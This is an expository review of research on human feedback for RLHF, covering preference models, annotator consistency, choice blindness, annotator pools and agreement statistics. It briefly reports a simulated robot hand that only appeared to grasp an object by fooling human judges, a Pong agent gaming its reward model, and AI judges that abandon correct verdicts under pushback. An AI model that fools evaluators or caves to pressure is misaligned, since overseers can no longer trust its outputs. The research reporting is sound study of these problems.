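The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the project, reports that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and they could only judge the result by eye because the task had no true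 reward.

People also had to keep judging as the agent improved. In one test with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies.

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from the same project. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that judges could estimate depth. The fix was easy once someone had spotted the trick, but no one would have spotted it from the comparisons alone.

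### Points scored or good decisions

Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges compare the total reward within each clip, which researchers call the *partial return*. But the contractors who rewarded progress in Enduro seem to have considered where the car was heading as well as what it had already scored.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by *regret*, a measure of how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

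regret = best total possible from the start − (points in the clip + best total possible from the end)

In a hypothetical delivery game, every move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 point the first time the van reaches it, and arriving at the destination adds 50. The van starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 45. In the first of two clips, the van makes two moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In the second, it makes two moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

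| | Away, with two coins | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best total possible from the end of the clip | 43 | 47 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 12% | 88% |

Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 and assume the same goal. If a judge chooses by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the developer will wrongly conclude that the two moves towards the destination earn more points than the two moves that collect coins.

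Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit and another of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because the crash comes after the clip ends. They expect most readers to prefer the second, which has the lower regret.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon's crowd-work platform. The participants learned a delivery game much like the one above, with its rewards translated into dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, where lower is better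 and random guessing scores 0.69. This corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of roughly 57% under the regret model and 54% under the partial return model.

Both models led to near-optimal driving with several hundred preferences or more, but with about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the partial return model, which performed worse than random driving without them.

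They also found a mathematical weakness in partial return. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. Changing the reward to +1 per step makes the best policy avoid the goal forever. The change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so a judge who follows partial return makes the same choices either way. Under the regret model, the choices would change because different actions become best. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem with partial return by changing their environments so that agents could not end an episode early, for example by falling over.

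The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Shown one clip of someone winning the lottery and another of someone who didn't buy a ticket, a judge who follows partial return prefers the clip of the winner, while a judge who follows regret prefers the other, assuming the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

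The regret model makes its own demanding assumption that judges can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with little expertise. They deliberately made the best route in their game hard to find, so participants could not always have known what was best, but the regret model still did better.

Some goals do not fit a sum of rewards for separate steps. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes training Hopper to do a double backflip from 300 human comparisons. The reward model had to account for the history of the jump, including the number of rotations, because the same position in mid-air can belong to a single or a double flip. An agent whose reward model used only the current moment failed to learn the double backflip.

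### Teaching judges to fit the model

Developers can also try to make people's choices fit the preference model already in use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways in the delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. All participants had learned the true reward, so any shift in their choices reflected how they applied a goal they already knew.

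| What changed | Target model | Choices moved towards the target | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown beside each clip | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
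| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the scores is not practical, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training people is practical but tiring. Participants who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game, about a spaceship, reported more trouble concentrating, and their choices moved no closer to regret. In that experiment, untrained participants' choices were already closer to regret than trained participants' choices were to partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people follow regret when they judge by intuition, and that asking them to calculate it may be counterproductive.

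The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" When the researchers instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes, choices moved slightly but significantly towards partial return. In a version of the game with random teleports, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van was likely to end up. This moved choices significantly towards regret, which was not the model the researchers intended.

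Each condition of the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged whether the learned rewards had improved by comparing graphs rather than by a statistical test. Even so, people with the same known goal gave different answers when the question changed, so it is hard to treat a person's comparison as a direct measure of their goal.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

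Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, but the agent in training may never behave that well. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that judges also consider what they believe the agent can do. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver but not for a clumsy one.

In a simple example, a safe action earns nothing and a risky one leads to a second decision, worth 10 points if the agent gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. A judge who expects perfect decisions prefers the risky action. If the trained agent gets the second decision right only 30% of the time, it loses an average of 4 points by following that preference. A judge who underestimates a good agent prefers the safe action, and the agent misses 10 points it could easily have earned.

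For an idealised version of this problem, Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

loss in expected return ≤ error in the judge's estimate of an action's value / (1 − γ)

The number γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the judge misjudges the value by 2 points, the trained agent loses at most 20 points. The proof assumes that judges make no random mistakes and that training satisfies every preference.

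One experiment tested whether beliefs affect real judges. One group of participants watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, a second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the car crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen it drive safely (p = 0.015).

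The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Of the 259 participants, only 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis counted only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about an agent can change preferences, but it leaves open how much those beliefs matter in ordinary annotation work.

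In a separate simulation, the agent had to cross a grid with cliffs while some of its moves were random. The simulated judge assumed a certain level of randomness, which could be wrong. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four levels tested. When half of the moves were random, the agent earned −7.4 points on average if the judge assumed the correct level and −8.5 if it assumed no randomness. The exception was the 10% level, where the agent earned 1.5 points with the correct assumption and 3.1 with the assumption of no randomness. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them its current behaviour.

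### Are people noisy maximisers?

In all of these models, people still choose what they prefer with a constant amount of noise. The formula for such choices is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and the Bradley-Terry formula is its version for two options. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner, 2023) summarises a paper by Lindner and Mennatallah El-Assady, which argues that this picture of people is too simple.

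Their first objection to using one fixed β for everyone is that people differ in personality and in what they know about the task and the system, so no single model will fit everybody. A fixed β also doesn't account for context. A doctor assessing an AI system's medical recommendations, for example, may be more careful than someone using an assistant on their phone. Finally, feedback changes during the interaction, as people learn about the system and become tired or lose interest.

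Lindner and El-Assady's paper reviews existing methods and sets out open problems, so it doesn't measure how much harm the simple model does. The experiments in small environments support parts of the paper's argument. Trainers adapted to the agent in the COACH study, the driving videos changed people's preferences, and participants got tired when calculating regret for a second game.

But a model can be wrong about people and still be good enough for a particular task. Christiano and colleagues used the simple formula, with a 10% allowance for random answers, to train a robot to do backflips. Lindner accepts that more realistic models will probably make learning harder, but he expects the resulting algorithms to be more robust outside the laboratory.

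### From short clips to long tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when a whole response counts as one decision, so the dispute matters little for most current training of language models. The two preference models also agree when both trajectories start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance.

Judging results and judging decisions can also lead to different preferences when a judge sees only part of a long task. Suppose two coding agents have each spent an hour on a day-long project. One has finished several features, while the other has written tests that will prevent serious mistakes later. Someone who judges by results so far prefers the first agent, but someone who judges by decisions may prefer the second. Judging by decisions also requires knowing how the rest of the project is likely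 to go, which depends on the agent's abilities. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be especially useful for training language models on long tasks, but they tested them only in grid games.

People can judge behaviour quickly only when the clips are short. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond very short clips, the time people needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. Training an agent to do a backflip took 900 comparisons of clips that lasted a second or two. Watching 900 pairs of one-hour recordings would take 1,800 hours. Judges could skim the recordings or read summaries, but then they would see only part of the work.

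Much of what RLHF assumes about judges also comes from these experiments. In the delivery games, participants practised with the true reward before they compared anything, so the studies could not test whether people have a stable goal of their own. Knox and colleagues could discard the data of anyone who preferred crashing the van into a sheep only because they already knew that outcome was worse.

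## Tests of whether one person judges consistently

Unlike the participants in the delivery games, annotators who compare chatbot answers have to supply their own standard. If they have one, they should usually make the same judgment when asked the same question again, and details unrelated to quality should have little effect on it. Survey researchers and psychologists tested people's judgments in both ways long before RLHF existed.

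### Answers without opinions

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On many issues, people's answers in one round poorly predicted their answers in the next. On most issues, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers four years apart would have differed more than answers two years apart. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers now call such answers *non-attitudes*. A vague question could also produce this pattern, because people with firm views might interpret it differently each time.

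In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic found that preferences can depend on the form of the question. People often chose a bet that would probably win a small prize over a riskier bet with a larger prize, but then put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 30% chance of $30, yet ask for more money to give up the second bet. Most of the reversals went in this direction, so random error is a poor explanation. A developer would therefore fit a higher reward to the safer bet using people's choices, but to the riskier bet using their prices.

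People can also fail to notice that their choice has been switched, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants to explain why they had chosen the face they were now looking at. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

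### Secretly swapped chatbot answers

Wu tested choice blindness in an ordinary RLHF task. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with only the answer they had selected and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that described it as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine of the 50 people objected to none.

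One participant chose an answer that said Lucifer's name "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

AI models sorted the explanations by what they described, and Wu reports that all the classifications then had a manual check.

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
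|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had selected | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| General praise that would fit either answer | 35.5% |

The 91% figure does not show that the original labels were wrong or unstable. The website recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap did not affect the original label. Someone can choose an answer for good reasons and forget its wording a moment later, or trust the page more than their own memory. Some people may also have noticed the swap but carried on with the task. Nine participants never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

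Over a third of the explanations fit the original choice, which suggests that some of the first judgements survived. The explanations also show that the reasons annotators give for choosing an answer can differ from their actual reasons. A company that asked annotators to review and explain their labels would probably miss many errors in how it had recorded those labels.

Older experiments that Wu cites give better evidence that preferences are unstable. People who mistakenly believed they had preferred a face they had rejected carried that preference into later choices. When experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, it changed how those people intended to vote. The obvious test for AI answers would be to show annotators the same pairs again without deception, which Wu leaves to future work.

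### Whether AI judges do better

Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges on 200 pairs of answers. After each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, the next message calmly said it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models tested included small or older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not apply to the strongest judges available in 2026.

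A model can detect the false claim by rereading its first reply, which is still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with models whose first reply gave only a letter, without reasons. Six models still detected nearly every false claim, but four did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, although its letter was still in the conversation.

Disagreement had a much larger effect. In another version, the message correctly named the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched in 91% of cases. The models switched even though their input still included their first choice, whereas the human participants mostly did not notice the change. In training, an AI judge usually gives one verdict and nobody disputes it. The weakness matters more if the answer being judged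 can contain arguments for a high score.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to test a judge's consistency is to ask the same question at two different times. Language technology researchers rarely do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a review of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive, of which only 56 reported a retest. In interviews for the same study, very few practitioners said they had measured this kind of consistency.

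In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) retested annotators on four language-labelling tasks and found that they gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time.

In some of the most detailed retests, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies had 82 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with their positions and the order of their features shuffled.

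In three of these pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and individuals made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. In the other three, people disagreed with each other, and individuals made their usual choice 86–88% of the time. Someone who made all 20 choices by flipping a coin would score about 59% on this measure, because it counts whichever option the person picked more often. A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time would answer differently on two occasions about 24% of the time, close to the figure for the language tasks.

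In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people and more complicated patients, and found that participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time. The researchers used each person's other choices to estimate how strongly they favoured one patient. People were less consistent when this estimated preference was weak.

The way people decided changed too. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of a person's choices, the models' predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants started to consider fewer factors, while others changed unpredictably. These figures may understate the problem, because the analysis included only people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, about a third of those who passed.

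Some changes in judgment came from thinking about the question. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), when the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count.

People seem to judge more consistently when the question is more factual. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the same pairs in reverse order.

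| Study | What people judged | Result when the question came up again |
|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Four language-labelling tasks | Inconsistent answers about 25% of the time |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney patients, where people agreed | Usual choice at least 99% of the time |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney patients, where people disagreed | Usual choice 86–88% of the time |
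| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney patients with more features | Departed from the usual choice 6–20% of the time |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of two AI answers | Average change of 0.21–0.33 points out of five |

None of these studies measured how often annotators choose the same answer when they see an ordinary RLHF comparison again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeating 5% of the items to measure this would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

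### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with examples from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots in which users scored the replies. In each example, the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once.

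| Kind of response | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
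| Measurement artifact: the task itself has gone wrong | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though it may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers found 44 such cases with a difference of at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they looked only at inconsistent scores, these numbers do not show how common each kind is among annotators' responses in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a real preference about the content, which helps explain why every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar small talk counted as a non-attitude. Some of the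 differences may simply reflect which other replies were shown. PRISM users often scored several replies side by side, and a plain greeting might score higher next to a rude one than next to a warmer one.

### How common inconsistency is

Ghafouri and colleagues counted how often the same person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart. For the PRISM dataset, their main analysis reports 20%, but an appendix reports 55% at the same similarity threshold, so it is hard to rely on either figure.

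They also used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Of 673 comparisons, 240 (36%) counted as inconsistent. However, the comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. If these cases are not counted as inconsistent, the rate falls to about 20%.

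The other three pairs give better evidence, because the two prompts in each pair asked for much the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these comparisons. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. Differences this large clearly show that annotators failed to apply the same standard twice, but three pairs are too few to give a general rate.

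### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts in *PluriHarms*. This figure does not come from asking anyone the same question twice. It relies on a ratio that they calculated for each annotator and topic, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the topic / average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings

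The ratio divides how much an annotator's ratings vary within a topic by how much they vary across random prompts, so a ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts on the same topic similarly. Most annotators' ratios averaged below 1.

Prompts on the same topic can differ in how harmful they are, so a high ratio doesn't always mean that an annotator is inconsistent. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from mild to horrific. One annotator rates them all between 90 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in order of severity. If their other ratings are similar, the second annotator has a much higher ratio, even if each would repeat their own ratings exactly a week later.

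Annotators with below-average ratios also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. But someone who considers nearly everything in a topic extremely harmful has little room to vary their ratings, so part of the effect may come from the measure itself.

To test how this affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view on whether each prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 labels compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts, 17 changes would be about 11%, and only the sum of the two counts would come close to 18.6%. A comparison with random halves would also help, because prompts near the midpoint of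 the scale can change label whichever annotators are removed.

The researchers then tried to predict the ratio from people's traits, including age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures. These traits explained almost none of the variation among 97 annotators, and the topic mattered more than the person. A company that wanted annotators with low ratios would therefore have to look at their judgements rather than rely on their backgrounds.

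### When an inconsistent judge is still useful

RLHF does not need judges who always give the same answer. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time will contradict themselves on 37.5% of repeated questions, but they still have a weak preference for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, A's latent reward is about 1.1 points higher. A contradiction rate of 25% would mean choosing A about 85% of the time, a gap of about 1.8 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a 75% preference can be reasonable, provided the variation comes from legitimate considerations.

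The kidney experiments fit this view quite well. People almost always repeated their choice when one patient had a clear advantage and changed their minds more often when the choice was close, as the formula predicts. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect annotators to have stable preferences in many RLHF tasks where one answer is clearly better.

People who have no preference may still favor one option consistently. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people examined four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Developers can cancel out a position effect by shuffling the order of answers. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of length or confidence, which are part of the answers themselves, so a habit of picking the longer answer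 becomes a systematic error.

Developers also can't train only on easy comparisons without losing information. Wu argues that close calls disproportionately influence what a reward model learns. As chatbots improve, annotators will probably see fewer obviously bad answers, so more of their comparisons will be close.

An annotator can be perfectly consistent and still judge the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always interprets "helpful" as "informative". This annotator would pass every retest, but a developer who wanted emotionally supportive answers would still draw the wrong conclusions from the ratings.

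### Whether there is a latent reward to learn

If people form preferences while answering, it is unclear what a reward model has learned. The latent reward may be an average of a person's varying judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever come to mind. The person who scored the reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may have thought of its fairness the first time and its evasiveness the second. With enough repeated judgements, a developer could estimate the average and train on it.

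A person's average judgment depends on how they are likely to encounter the question. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, people tended to choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Neither method is neutral, and averaging their results would require deciding how much weight to give each. A developer can still learn a useful reward from such judgments, but it will partly reflect the method the developer chose.

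A person's real preference may instead be the one they would have after careful thought. This fits the people who changed their minds about a patient's dependants when they considered their reasons. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. But choices alone are not enough to tell which kind of change occurred. Someone also has to decide how much reflection is enough and what information people should have. These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

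*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that some values cannot be compared on a single scale. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. A judge could then assess whether an answer meets the standards rather than report which answer they like.

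Asking judges to apply an agreed standard, rather than say what they like, would help when their preferences are unsettled but the standard is clear. If people have agreed that a chatbot should stay neutral about public figures, the reply about Kanye West meets the standard whatever mood the judge is in. Judges would still need to be consistent. *PluriHarms* asked people to judge harm rather than say what they liked, and the wording of a prompt still affected their ratings. An agreed standard would give a developer grounds to call at least one of the two reactor ratings a mistake, but somebody would still have to notice that both prompts are requests for the same thing.

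## Who the judges are and how far they agree

Two annotators can each judge consistently and still disagree. Developers pool the choices of many annotators to train a reward model, so what the model learns depends on who the annotators are and how developers handle their disagreements.

### Small pools of paid annotators

OpenAI found the roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors had done well on a screening test that measured how they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company admitted from a waiting list that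 started with its own employees.

Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this taught the model to hedge. For example, when someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser process at Anthropic. The company invited experienced US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work platform, to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers then reviewed the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote well and with variety. They assumed that interesting writers would also be good judges, and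 did not select workers by the quality of their labels.

Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, although it told them that lying isn't helpful. It did not expect them to check many facts. They often preferred answers with links that did not work, though they could have found this out by clicking on them.

*WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, also relied on a small group. It used 56 contractors, and the top five provided about half of the data. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and all went through a paid trial of a few hours. A comparison took them about ten minutes on average. Each of the top five supplied about 10% of the data on average, so if one of them tended to favour long answers, that could noticeably affect the reward model.

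The WebGPT contractors earned an hourly wage, and Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work by paying hourly than by paying per task. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project that trained separate models of reward and harm, reports an estimated wage of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average.

### International participants, users and specialists

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was unclear how to collect feedback on highly subjective values without bias. Hannah Rose Kirk then led PRISM, a 2024 dataset that covers a much wider range of people. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples that resembled the populations of Britain and the United States. They answered a survey about themselves, then held about 8,000 conversations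 with 21 language models and scored the replies. Some conversations were on topics they chose, and others were about values or controversial issues.

PRISM links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether different groups have different preferences. With most RLHF data, the reward model gets no information about the judge's identity. PRISM still leaves out most of the world's people, because nearly all of its conversations were in English and its participants were people who sign up for paid online studies.

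Ordinary users rate answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while an annotator has to guess. But nobody selects or trains them, and the people who click a rating button may differ from those who never do.

Data companies also recruit doctors, lawyers and academics. Surge AI, which supplied most of the WebGPT contractors, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and now emphasises specialised fields such as medicine and law. In 2025 it had about 110 employees, and Reuters reported that it had contracted more than a million annotators. A proposed class action from May 2025 accuses the company of wrongly treating annotators as independent contractors instead of employees.

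*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges, chooses its experts. Those who help write its standards include former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. Those who apply the standards include tenured scholars and journalists who have covered the same subject for decades. Candidates first work through practice cases, some deliberately ambiguous, and the company looks at how carefully they reason rather than whether they reach its own answer.

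### Annotators who use chatbots

Some people who accept annotation work let a chatbot do it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to shorten summaries of medical papers. They estimated from keystrokes and an automatic detector of machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

This was a writing task, where pasting in a chatbot's text saves a lot of effort. Picking one of two short answers takes less work, so annotators may be less tempted to use a chatbot, but the temptation may be stronger when a comparison takes ten minutes. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, they will agree with each other more often, and a developer could mistake this agreement for a sign of better data.

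### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. Judges who guess also agree sometimes: half the time with two options, and a quarter of the time with four. *Chance-corrected agreement* allows for this:

chance-corrected agreement = (raw agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 5% of answers as dangerous and give the same label to 95% of all answers. If each had flagged 5% of answers at random, they would have agreed 90.5% of the time, so their chance-corrected agreement is 0.47.

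For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between judges + remaining variation)

By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are excellent. Another measure for ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, compares how much judges differ on the same answer with how much ratings drawn at random from the whole set differ. It is negative when judges of the same answer differ more than the random ratings do.

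The common version of the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha are both lower when some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge gives half of the answers a 4 and the rest a 5, while a strict judge gives every answer two points less. They rank the answers identically, but the ICC is only 0.11, because nearly all the variation is between the judges, and alpha is −0.6. If these judges had compared pairs of answers, as annotators do in RLHF, they would have agreed whenever one answer was better.

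### Agreement in the main datasets

The last column of this table applies the formula for chance-corrected agreement, assuming that people who guess choose each option equally often.

| Project | Who was compared | Options | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators who made the training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who made no training data | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
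| *WebGPT* | Annotators with each other | 2, or neutral | 73% | about 0.46 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and annotators, on the sentiment of texts | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and annotators, on summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |

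After correcting for chance, the agreement figures in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project on training language models with human choices, are similar to Anthropic's, though the raw figures are much lower. Agreeing 46% of the time on four options is about as good as agreeing 63% of the time on two. Anthropic's figure may also be too low, because it comes from only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect these were unusually difficult, since their reward model also did worse on them than on the rest of the test data.

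InstructGPT's second group of annotators came from the same suppliers but had not taken the screening test, and they agreed with each other more often than the screened group did. So the screening is unlikely to explain the fairly high agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The contractors seem to have had similar tastes, but these results are weak evidence about the tastes of people OpenAI would not have hired.

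Developers often can't tell which of their examples are controversial. In the InstructGPT data, most comparisons had only one labeller each, because a second label would have cost more. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey by Casper and colleagues for the claim that most major RLHF papers leave agreement statistics out of their methods sections.

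High agreement doesn't rule out systematic errors either, such as a shared liking for answers with impressive but broken links.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

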